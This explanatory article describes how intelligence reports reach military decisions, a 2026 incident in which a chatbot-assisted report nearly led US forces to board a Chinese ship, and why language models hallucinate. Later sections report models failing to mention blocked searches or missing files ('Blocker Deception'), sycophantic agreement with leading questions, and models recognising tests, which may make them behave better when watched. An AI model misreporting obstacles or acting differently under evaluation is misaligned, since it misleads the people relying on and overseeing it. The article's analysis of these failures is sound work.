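# False intelligence reports written with AI, and how they reach decisions to board ships and strike targets

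## What is an intelligence report, and how does it reach a commander?

An intelligence report is a document in a standard format that passes information or a judgement from an analyst to military users. Most are short, such as a page about one phone call or a new roof in a satellite photograph. Most change nothing, but some lead to military action. In the United States, the "intelligence community" writes these reports. It consists of the CIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications), the Defense Intelligence Agency and more than a dozen other bodies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) writes the rules they share.

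Analysts now also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read raw material and draft text. These systems sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which pass through the same channels as true ones if they are in the right format. Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that this happened in spring 2026, when the US military began planning a response to a false report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship.

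### From an intercepted call to an operations staff

In an invented example, a listening station records a phone call in which a warehouse manager tells a driver that "the pumps" will arrive on Thursday. The recording is signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Agencies also collect information from human informants, satellites, and publicly available material (open-source intelligence).

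A linguist translates the call, and an officer at the collecting agency writes up who spoke to whom, when and in what words, perhaps with a note that the manager once worked for a weapons programme. In this raw report, the officer claims only that the call took place and that the speakers used these words. It is still unknown whether the pumps exist, and whether they will serve a uranium enrichment plant or something civilian, such as a swimming pool. American raw reports commonly carry a printed warning that they are "not finally evaluated intelligence". Someone at the agency checks the report before release, mainly for format, classification and the safety of the source.

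An analyst, often at a different agency, then reads the report alongside everything else on the subject, including photographs of the warehouse, customs records and older reports about the manager. She concludes that the pumps are probably for enrichment and makes that case in a written assessment, which is called finished intelligence. Her supervisor reviews the draft, and colleagues who cover related subjects usually do too. The agency then distributes it over classified networks. The intelligence staff at a military headquarters picks it up and briefs the operations staff, the officers who plan what the force will do. They turn it into options, such as watching the warehouse, stopping the truck or bombing the building. The commander chooses among these options, and may have seen only a single line about the pumps on a slide.

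Raw reports circulate on the same networks as finished ones, and an operations staff at war can act on one before any analyst has assessed it. Such a report may have had no independent review, which applies mostly to finished intelligence. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, quoted on ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*, calls for someone to be responsible for the quality of "finished intelligence products". ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 rulebook better known as Directive 206, defines an analytic product partly as one the agency has "reviewed or validated", but sets no such condition for raw reports.

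Even for finished intelligence, review is not fully independent, because the agency that wrote the product also reviews it. ODNI runs its own evaluations under its *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, but they concentrate on subjects that officials pick each year, and the findings go into training and reports to Congress. These evaluations are useful for learning from bad reports but poorly suited to stopping one before it goes out. ODNI also lists a 2020 policy on revising and recalling intelligence products after release.

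### Grading sources, and telling likelihood from confidence

Many Western militaries grade raw information with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source's record, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). The number rates the item itself, from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that nobody has grounds to judge, not that the source or item is worse than an E or a 5. A doubtful rumour from an informant with a good record might be graded B4. The phone call is harder to grade because, although the recording is certainly authentic, the manager may be lying or joking, or may know that someone is listening.

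Finished American intelligence products use prose for the same purpose. Under Directive 206, the analyst attaches a "source descriptor", a short account of a source's strengths and weaknesses that covers its access to the facts, its motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary planted it. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base that identifies the sources the main judgements depend on and the sources that conflict.

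Judgements need a different vocabulary, and outsiders often confuse two of its terms, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the grounds are for that estimate. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The analyst with one phone call may think it 70 per cent likely that the pumps are for enrichment but have low confidence in that figure, because a single new document could overturn it.

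Directive 203 fixes the words for likelihood. Analysts must pick from one of two sets of terms, and ODNI discourages mixing them.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
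| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are so wide that a perfectly calibrated analyst who writes "likely" will be wrong between one time in five and nearly half the time. Confidence levels have no percentages. They depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. To keep confidence separate from likelihood, the directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence.

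### What Directives 203 and 206 require

The American standards were adopted after two failures, the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to an opinion piece on The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the legal mandate to the 2004 Act, which led ODNI to formalise the standards in Directive 203.

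That directive requires analysis to be objective, free of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts must describe their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and judgement, and weigh alternative explanations. They must also show why the matter is relevant to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgements, be as accurate as the information allows, and use pictures where they help.

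Under the rule about separating evidence from judgement, a reader of the assessment about the pumps should be able to see that "the manager mentioned pumps" is information from a source, "the manager still works for the weapons programme" is an assumption, and "the pumps are for enrichment" is a judgement. If the argument depends on the assumption, the analyst has to state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The analyst should also consider the swimming pool explanation, since the directive calls for plausible alternatives, especially where uncertainty is large.

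Under Directive 206, the analyst adds a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote states who produced the source and when, with a label precise enough for a reader to find it. It should point to the most original usable source, such as the report of a phone call rather than a later memo repeating it. If a source might disappear, such as a web posting or a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. These requirements give a finished report much of its provenance, which is the record of where each claim came from and what happened to it before it reached the report.

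The coverage has gaps that matter for military use. Directive 206 applies only to types of product on a central list, which ODNI compiles from the agencies' own nominations, and an agency can ask for exemptions. In a crisis, or for "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", an agency may send the product out first and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days, by which time a commander may already have acted on it. Both directives also bind only the intelligence community and any other office that senior officials designate, so an intelligence cell in a military headquarters does not automatically fall under them.

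Neither directive appears to have changed in substance in 2025 or 2026. *IC Analytic Standards* reports that the Director of National Intelligence approved the analytic standards again in June 2023. The amendments printed with Directive 203 concern annual training and the office of the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. An archived July 2026 copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list still includes both directives, under a notice that the community's policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, has no version of either directive later than January 2015, but this is weak evidence because the list omits known amendments to 203. Either directive could also have been rewritten since July 2026.

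ODNI has supplemented its older rules with new ones. In December 2024 it issued a standard on citing open sources, which also covers citing AI-generated material, according to Federal News Network. The standard includes an instruction to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, was signed in January 2025 and has been lightly amended since. Under it, staff remain accountable for analysis they base on AI. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it. Where relevant, agencies must also design and deploy AI so that analysts can still comply with Directives 203 and 206.

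Directive 505 has a large exception. Apart from one clause on risk management, it does not apply to AI that is available to everyone free of charge and on the same terms, as long as no agency has modified it and staff use it lawfully and within policy. An unmodified free chatbot fits that description. An article in The Cipher Brief welcomes the directive but argues that the tradecraft standards themselves should cover the data that goes into an AI tool, the prompts analysts type and why they chose a particular model. That seems right given the text of Directives 203 and 206, because an analyst can follow all the endnote rules without recording the prompt that produced a paragraph.

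### What a language model does, and what "hallucination" covers

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. An analyst can paste forty intercepts into a chatbot or drafting tool and get a one-page summary in seconds.

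Intelligence agencies were using AI well before the generative AI boom. An Associated Press account in Fortune (2024) reports that a Silicon Valley firm used it in that period to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the US government, and that the results far exceeded human-only analysis. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, listed possible uses for language models by questioning Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and assessing its answers. The list includes translating intercepted text, summarising briefings and operational reports, combining material from several kinds of source, and drafting reports, but it does not record what analysts actually do with these tools. Copilot, then running on a model now well out of date, did well at summarising a handbook and a mission report. However, it gave different answers to the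 same questions on different days, which Johansson and Riihonen considered a major concern for military use.

Each of these jobs happens at a different stage between the phone call and the commander. Drafting comes late, when a supervisor may still compare the text with its sources. Translation comes before the raw report exists. If a model mistranslates the manager's word for "pumps", the raw report records the error as evidence, and an analyst who follows the endnote back to that report will find the same error.

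"Hallucination" is the usual name for a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Some object that the word suggests a mind seeing things, and some researchers prefer "confabulation". A more practical objection is that it covers errors with little in common. Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the warehouse file. The model might give the delivery day as Tuesday, which contradicts the transcript. It might add that the pumps come from a firm in Hamburg, which is not in the file but could be true. It might cite a report number that does not exist. Or it might drop the doubt from "the pumps may be for enrichment" and write "the pumps are for enrichment".

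The complaint is fair, because these errors call for different checks. Anyone with the transcript can catch the wrong day, and a database search exposes the invented report number. Confirming or ruling out the firm in Hamburg takes research. The missing "may" is very hard to notice without the original for comparison. The broad word is still useful in intelligence work, because an operations officer reading the finished page sees all four errors the same way, as plain sentences in an official format. But the word doesn't cover omissions. If the driver laughed and asked whether the pool would be ready by summer, and the summary leaves that out, every sentence in the summary may be accurate and the commander will still have the wrong idea about the pumps.

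## What happened to the report about the Chinese ship in 2026?

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated within the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship. Just before they were due to act, officials found that an analyst had used a chatbot to help produce the report, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

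Nearly everything publicly known about the episode comes from Lillis and Cohen's CNN article of 18 September 2026, which relies on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a post on a technology news site, quotes the central passage at length. Other outlets have retold the rest with small changes that sometimes matter.

### From the manifest to the boarding party

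The episode began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, its declared list of cargo. According to Lillis and Cohen, this intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special operations forces in the Pacific. An analyst then asked a chatbot about it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the analyst's material as intelligence "related to" the manifest, so the analyst may never have had the cargo list itself.

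The chatbot merged open-source intelligence with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. For a merchant ship, open sources would typically include tracking data, port records and company websites.

It is unclear how the signals intelligence got into the conversation. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as writing that the chatbot "fused together" the two kinds of material and that the secret part was "in government holdings", which sounds like a tool that could search classified files. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, describes the analyst as using the chatbot to combine the material, which could just as well mean pasting intercepts into it. The difference matters because an analyst who pastes in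 intercepts has at least chosen them and probably read them, while a chatbot that does its own searching can base its answer on documents the analyst has never opened.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The wording of the chatbot's first answer is not public, so it is hard to say which step did more damage. The chatbot may have written that the goods "could be" for a weapons programme, and the second step may have removed the doubt, or the first answer may already have expressed certainty and the second step only reformatted it.

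The report then circulated within the military. A conclusion about what a cargo is for would normally be a judgement and belong in finished intelligence, which a supervisor usually reviews. But Schuler and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* both retell the episode step by step, and neither mentions a review between the formatting and the circulation. CNN's sources may not have talked about review. Or there may have been no review, since the analyst worked for a special operations command, and ODNI's directives do not automatically bind intelligence staff at a military headquarters.

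The military quickly drew up plans to intercept the ship, which means to stop it at sea and, where necessary, board and search it. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Officials looked harder at the report only after this, and discovered the use of AI and the mistake about the cargo. They halted the operation before anyone reached the ship. The fact that officials had to discover the use of AI suggests that the report carried no clear notice of it, or that readers had missed the notice.

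No exact date for the episode is public. US aircraft were attacking Iran by 3 March, according to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Pentagon leaders briefed reporters on 8 April, after the announcement of a two-week ceasefire, according to a caption in Raw Story. The Maritime Executive places the episode at the height of the conflict, so March or early April is a reasonable guess.

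### What CNN's sources said

CNN had four sources for the episode, but its article does not attribute every claim to all four. The passage on Slashdot attributes the main claims as follows.

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and "another source familiar with the incident" |
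| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Officials re-examined the report and found the chatbot's error | No source given in that sentence |

At least three people therefore spoke about the preparations. The wording about the aircraft leaves open whether "another source" was one of the four or a fifth person. In CNN's version, one person described both the boarding party and the aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the information about the aircraft to "the two other sources", so in its version nobody described both.

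The discovery of the error is the most important part of the story and has the vaguest sourcing. Presumably some or all of the four sources described it, because otherwise CNN could have reported only a cancelled boarding, with no link to AI. But readers cannot tell how many of them did, or whether any of them took part in the discovery or only heard about it later.

Several headlines repeated the quotation "almost started a war", which is one person's opinion of how China would have reacted. CNN itself wrote, more mildly, that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. A boarding might also have ended in a bitter diplomatic row, as in 1993, when a search of the Chinese ship Yinhe for chemical weapons ingredients found none.

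The account is probably right in outline. It is specific, it embarrasses an institution the sources apparently know from the inside, and several people gave overlapping details. But the four sources may not be independent. If all of them had read the same internal review of the incident, they would share its mistakes. Officials who think the Pentagon is adopting AI too fast would also have a motive to bring this story to reporters. The planned interception is the most credible part of the account, while the details of what the analyst typed and what the chatbot did with it are much less certain.

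The later coverage shouldn't make anyone more confident in CNN's story, because these outlets were all repeating it. Treating their articles as separate confirmations would be circular reporting, in which one claim is repeated in several documents and mistaken for several independent claims.

### How the story changed in retelling

The retellings disagree about who made the mistake. The Straits Times ran a story from the news agency AFP under a summary line that blames an analyst for misidentifying the material, but the story itself blames the chatbot. Both accounts are defensible, since the chatbot produced the false statement and the analyst sent it out as intelligence. But if the chatbot misidentified the material, the analyst may not have looked at the evidence at all, which is a different failure from misjudging it.

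CNN and the Jerusalem Post also differ on who found the problem. In CNN's account, "officials" dug into a report "put together by a special operations command analyst" and found it. The Jerusalem Post says a special operations command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. This looks like a slip in condensing CNN's sentence, in which the analyst appears just before the word "found". The Jerusalem Post's version either credits the analyst who wrote the false report with exposing it or adds a second analyst whom CNN did not mention. CNN's version is the one to follow, because the Jerusalem Post was summarising CNN and cites no source of its own.

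Other changes make the story more dramatic or more complete. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) states in its summary line that the US "nearly attacked" the ship, although CNN described a planned interception and boarding. An armed boarding can turn violent, but its purpose is to search a ship. Feng attributes "entirely false" to CNN's "sources", but only one person said it. Raw Story places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific. That may be right, but CNN linked that command to the reporting on the manifest and called the analyst only "a special operations command analyst".

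The Maritime Executive adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage. The other retellings don't mention this, though it is a natural assumption since nobody boarded the ship. The same article cites CNN's sources as saying that comparable errors had happened before. If so, the public has heard of this one because it came so close to an armed operation. The article gives no example of an earlier error, so readers can't judge how comparable they were.

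The ship's destination is a more important detail. At least one repost of the story has the ship "bound for Iran", but The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify where it was going. China has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so weapons components on a Chinese ship would be alarming mainly if they were going to someone else, and the war makes Iran the obvious candidate. But the accounts of the intelligence report mention only "a nuclear weapons program", not whose it was. Whoever wrote the repost may have assumed it was Iran's, so the destination should count as unknown until someone finds a source for it.

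### Was it invention, misreading or a bad inference?

The word "hallucination" fits this case without explaining it. At least three kinds of error could have produced the same sentence in the report.

Suppose the ship was carrying frequency converters, electrical devices that control the speed of motors in ordinary factories and of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The chatbot would have invented the claim about weapons if nothing in the intelligence was about weapons. It would have misread the manifest if the goods were listed by a code or a Chinese trade name and it mistook them for an item used only in weapons work. It would have made a bad inference if it identified the converters correctly, found an intercept in which the buyer's name resembled that of a weapons laboratory, and concluded more than those two facts supported.

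A bad inference by the chatbot seems the most likely explanation, ahead of a misreading or pure invention. CNN reported that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", which implies that there was some real material to identify and so fits invention least well. The merging of open and secret sources points towards inference in particular, because the purpose of merging them is to connect scattered facts. Raw Story's headline has the chatbot "inventing" a smuggling threat, and The Maritime Executive writes that it "made up a conclusion", but neither cites any evidence beyond CNN's. The case for a bad inference is still weak, because it rests on a few words chosen by journalists who may not have had these distinctions in mind.

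A bad inference would also make the episode less specific to AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts working without language models at most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, when the tubes were for rockets. Bad inferences are difficult to catch by looking up the sources. Someone who checked the report on the ship against the manifest would notice an item that the chatbot had invented or misnamed, but might miss a bad inference because every cited fact could be accurate.

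The intelligence itself could also have been wrong, for example because an intercept was mistranslated or a record belonged to another ship. The chatbot would then have repeated someone else's error. CNN attributes the error to the chatbot, but its account doesn't give enough detail to rule out faulty intelligence.

### The cargo, the tool and the order to board

CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, as Schuler and The Jerusalem Post both report. Nobody boarded the ship to check, so the basis for calling the report "false" is unclear. Officials may have had a reliable cargo list that contradicted the report. Or they may have found only that the underlying intelligence did not support the chatbot's conclusion, which would make the report unfounded without proving that the ship was innocent. The source who called it "entirely false" evidently thought the matter was settled, as presumably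 did whoever cancelled the operation, but the public has not seen their grounds.

Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive gives the ship's name, flag or position, though both write for the shipping industry, whose readers would want to know. "Chinese" could mean that the ship flew the Chinese flag, or only that a Chinese company owned or operated it.

CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng. If it was an ordinary public chatbot, and the analyst gave it signals intelligence, then the episode involved a serious leak of secrets as well as a false report. If it was a government system, the error came from a tool that officials had encouraged the analyst to use. The type of chatbot also affects which rules applied, because ODNI's directive on AI largely exempts free, unmodified public chatbots, though the directive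 might not have covered this analyst in any case. Without the tool's name, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was current or badly out of date, or try to reproduce the mistake.

The accounts are equally vague about who stopped the operation. "Officials" could mean intelligence officers at the headquarters running the operation, lawyers, or staff in Washington. More importantly, the accounts don't explain what made them look again. If every planned boarding gets a final review of the intelligence behind it, a routine safeguard worked, although alarmingly late. But the outcome may have depended on luck, with one officer happening to find a phrase odd and asking where it came from. CNN's phrase "dug deeper" could describe either possibility, though the two would justify very different levels of worry about the next false report.

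The preparations do not show how close the boarding was, because armed personnel can prepare and aircraft can take off before a commander gives the final order. The aircraft may have been there to watch the ship or to support the boarding party. The accounts do not name the commander in charge or say whether the defense secretary or the president knew of the plan. CNN's statement that the discovery came "only just before the planned operation" is the best evidence that the boarding was imminent, but it does not show whether anyone had approved it.

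### The official response

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not reply to CNN's questions about the episode, according to Schuler. Raw Story writes that they "declined to comment", which would mean that they answered and refused. Neither confirmed nor denied the story in the initial coverage. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East and so would be expected to run such an operation, also did not immediately respond to a request for comment, The Straits Times reports. The lack of comment is weak evidence either way, because the military often refuses to discuss intelligence matters whether the reporting is right or wrong.

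The public reaction was louder, with alarm and outrage on social media within hours of CNN's article, according to Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026). The timing was awkward for both governments because Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September. The Jerusalem Post reported that he and President Trump were expected to discuss artificial intelligence.

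The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded on 20 September with an article that was restrained, given that it concerned a plan to board a Chinese ship. Feng presented the episode as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. The article quoted Shen Yi, who directs an institute on the governance of cyberspace at Fudan University in Shanghai. He acknowledged that AI appeals to the US military because it can shorten analysis and speed up decisions, but warned of the risks when speed takes precedence over verification. Shen is an academic, so his remarks are not an official Chinese position. Still, a state newspaper published them four days before the visit, which suggests that Beijing was not eager to quarrel publicly over the ship.

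## How does a language model come to state something false about the evidence?

The documents about the Chinese ship are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the chatbot's answer. An invented case with two short documents allows such a comparison. An analyst has a line from a ship's manifest, "static converters, 8504.40, 40 units", and an English translation of an intercepted message: "The buyer is Tolvar Engineering. They need the converters before the end of the month." She pastes both into a chatbot and asks which nuclear weapons components the ship is carrying and who is buying them.

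The chatbot answers: "The ship is carrying 40 frequency converters for uranium centrifuges, which Tolvar Engineering is buying for its nuclear weapons programme."

Customs services around the world use the code 8504.40 for static converters, which change electricity from one form to another. The code covers frequency converters, but also laptop power supplies and phone chargers, so the answer is far more specific than the code.

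| Words in the answer | Does the manifest support them? | Does the message support them? |
|---|---|---|
| "The ship is carrying 40 … converters" | Yes, if the declaration is honest | No, it mentions no ship or quantity |
| "frequency" | No, the code covers other converters too | No |
| "for uranium centrifuges" | No | No |
| "which" (the same converters) | No, it names no buyer | No, it names no ship |
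| "Tolvar Engineering is buying" | No | Yes, for converters of some kind |
| "for its nuclear weapons programme" | No | No |

The easiest of these to miss is the word "which". It implies that the converters on the ship are the ones Tolvar wants, although Tolvar's could be on another ship, or could be catalytic converters for cars. An answer that kept to the evidence would state that the manifest declares 40 static converters, a category that includes ordinary power supplies, that Tolvar wants converters of some kind, and that neither document connects the two or mentions weapons.

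The chatbot's answer is a hallucination even if it turns out to be true. It might be worth following up as a hunch, for instance by finding out who made the converters and what they can do.

### Predicting text without a list of facts

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it gives high probability to text like the text it has processed. The same numbers store its grammar and what it has learned about the world, and it has no separate list of verified facts. Articles about nuclear smuggling often mention frequency converters and centrifuges together, so in an answer about weapons, "for uranium centrifuges" is a likely continuation of "frequency converters", regardless of what is in the crates.

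False statements in the training text contribute to a language model's errors, but models would make errors even if every training sentence were true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed this for a simplified setting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know".

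Their argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. Then test this sorter on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. If nothing in the training text separates the two, the sorter will do badly, which means that the model is giving too much probability to false statements. Since it writes according to those probabilities, it will produce them. The result, roughly, is:

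error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two correction terms

One correction is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other when the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next. For facts like these, the minimum error rate depends on the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the paper's formula lowers that minimum by only about one percentage point, before any allowance for poor calibration. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for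 estimating what a sample has missed. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

The theorem is most useful for showing where a model's recall is weakest. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training text. The cargo of a particular merchant ship in a given week probably appears there once or not at all, so an analyst who has found a chatbot reliable on famous facts has learned little about its reliability on the cargo. The theorem does not prove that every chatbot must hallucinate. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and Kalai and Vempala point out that developers' later training reduces hallucination but makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

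### Why a model guesses

A model with no good basis for an answer could still decline to give one. But Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) blames the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of scoring, and declining to answer has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten widely used tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing hallucinations. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests and end up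 with models that guess.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the same research, gives figures for two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. o4-mini scores two points higher if only correct answers count. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

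Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in a test's instructions. The instructions might be to answer only if more than 90 per cent confident, with one point for a right answer, nine points off for a wrong one and zero for declining to answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. An intelligence user might want an even higher threshold before a chatbot states what a cargo is for.

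The incentive to guess is real, but the paper is less convincing about how much hallucination that incentive explains. It relies on theory and a survey of tests, and includes no experiment showing that hallucination falls when developers change the scoring. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which can penalise wrong guesses in its own training whatever public leaderboards reward.

### Misread codes, names and translations

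Guessing explains errors about facts the model does not have. A model can also make errors about text it has been given. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which may contain a whole word or just a few letters. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten separate trials DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The company's reasoning model, R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

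Current models are much better at this sort of thing, but manifests are full of strings in which one character can change the meaning. Changing 8504.40 to 8504.50 turns the converters into inductors, coils of wire that store energy in a magnetic field. The answer about Tolvar contains a subtler misreading. It treats a code that covers many products as if it meant only the product that suits a story about weapons.

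Everyday words can also be ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues mention a question about phones that a model answers for mobile phones when the user meant landlines. Nobody could detect that error from the question and answer alone, because neither shows what the user meant. "Converters" in the intercepted message is ambiguous too, and translation can make the problem worse. The Russian word *preobrazovatel* can mean an electrical converter or a transducer, a device such as a pressure sensor. A human or machine translator has to choose one, and the English text will not show that there was a choice. Spoken intercepts must first be transcribed, which can introduce more errors. A NATO team whose work Johansson and Riihonen describe stressed that models need accurate knowledge of military language and jargon, which is presumably scarcer in training text than ordinary speech.

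In intelligence work, the most dangerous errors probably involve names. A name in Arabic or Chinese script can have several spellings in Latin letters, and unrelated firms can share a spelling. If the training text mentions a weapons laboratory called the Tolvar Institute, a model may attribute the laboratory's history to Tolvar Engineering. That would explain the words "its nuclear weapons programme", which nothing in the message supports.

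### Joining documents under a leading question

Facts that a writer puts next to each other are usually related. Models learn from text written this way, so a model given two documents in one prompt probably tends to connect them, even when they came from different files.

Connecting scattered facts is also part of an intelligence analyst's job, so the inference is not wrong in itself. But the answer does not show that it depends on three assumptions: that the crates contain frequency converters, that Tolvar's order is on this ship, and that Tolvar is working on weapons. If each is 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, which is generous, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent, which an analyst would have to call "unlikely" under Directive 203.

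The wording of the analyst's question makes a false answer more likely. By asking which weapons components are on board, the analyst assumes that there are some, and an answer that names components fits the question better than one that rejects this premise. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement, so chatbots learn a habit of agreeing, usually called sycophancy. OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the improvements in GPT-5 in 2025, but a general improvement does not show how often a newer model would reject the premise of a question about a cargo. The analyst would do better to ask what the manifest shows and what, if anything, connects it to the message.

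An early mistake can lead to later ones, because the model predicts each word partly from what it has already written. Kalai and colleagues list this "snowballing" among the causes that other researchers have proposed. Once the answer about Tolvar includes the word "frequency", the model is more likely to mention centrifuges, and once it has mentioned centrifuges, it is more likely to mention a weapons programme.

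### Leaving out a failed search

Suppose the analyst also asks the chatbot to look up Tolvar's other customers in a company register, and the register is offline. The chatbot might falsely write that the search found no civilian customers. Or it might not mention the register, so that she assumes the check turned up nothing important. Either way, the failed search makes the weapons theory look slightly more likely to her.

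OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. It then counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent this behaviour. The tenfold difference is a big improvement, but an analyst cannot tell from the ratio alone how often to expect the problem.

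In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Training that rewards work for looking finished could produce this behaviour without the intent that the heading suggests.

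Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary on the system card, is suspicious of the reassuring part of these results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and he expects test results to become more misleading over time. If models behave better when they detect a test, omissions could be more common in real work than the scores suggest.

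These tests do not cover classified networks, where a search may run without error but skip files that the analyst has no clearance to see. The model then gets no sign that anything is missing, so it has no problem to report.

### How often current models are wrong from memory

The best figures for late 2026 measure how well models recall facts from memory, without documents to consult. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A correct answer adds to a model's score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so a net score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

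In November 2025 even the best models scored only slightly above zero on *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version that drops questions most models had come to answer correctly. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model's 79 per cent right implies about 12 per cent wrong. Memorised answers do not seem to explain the scores, because models do about equally well on the published questions and on those the company keeps private.

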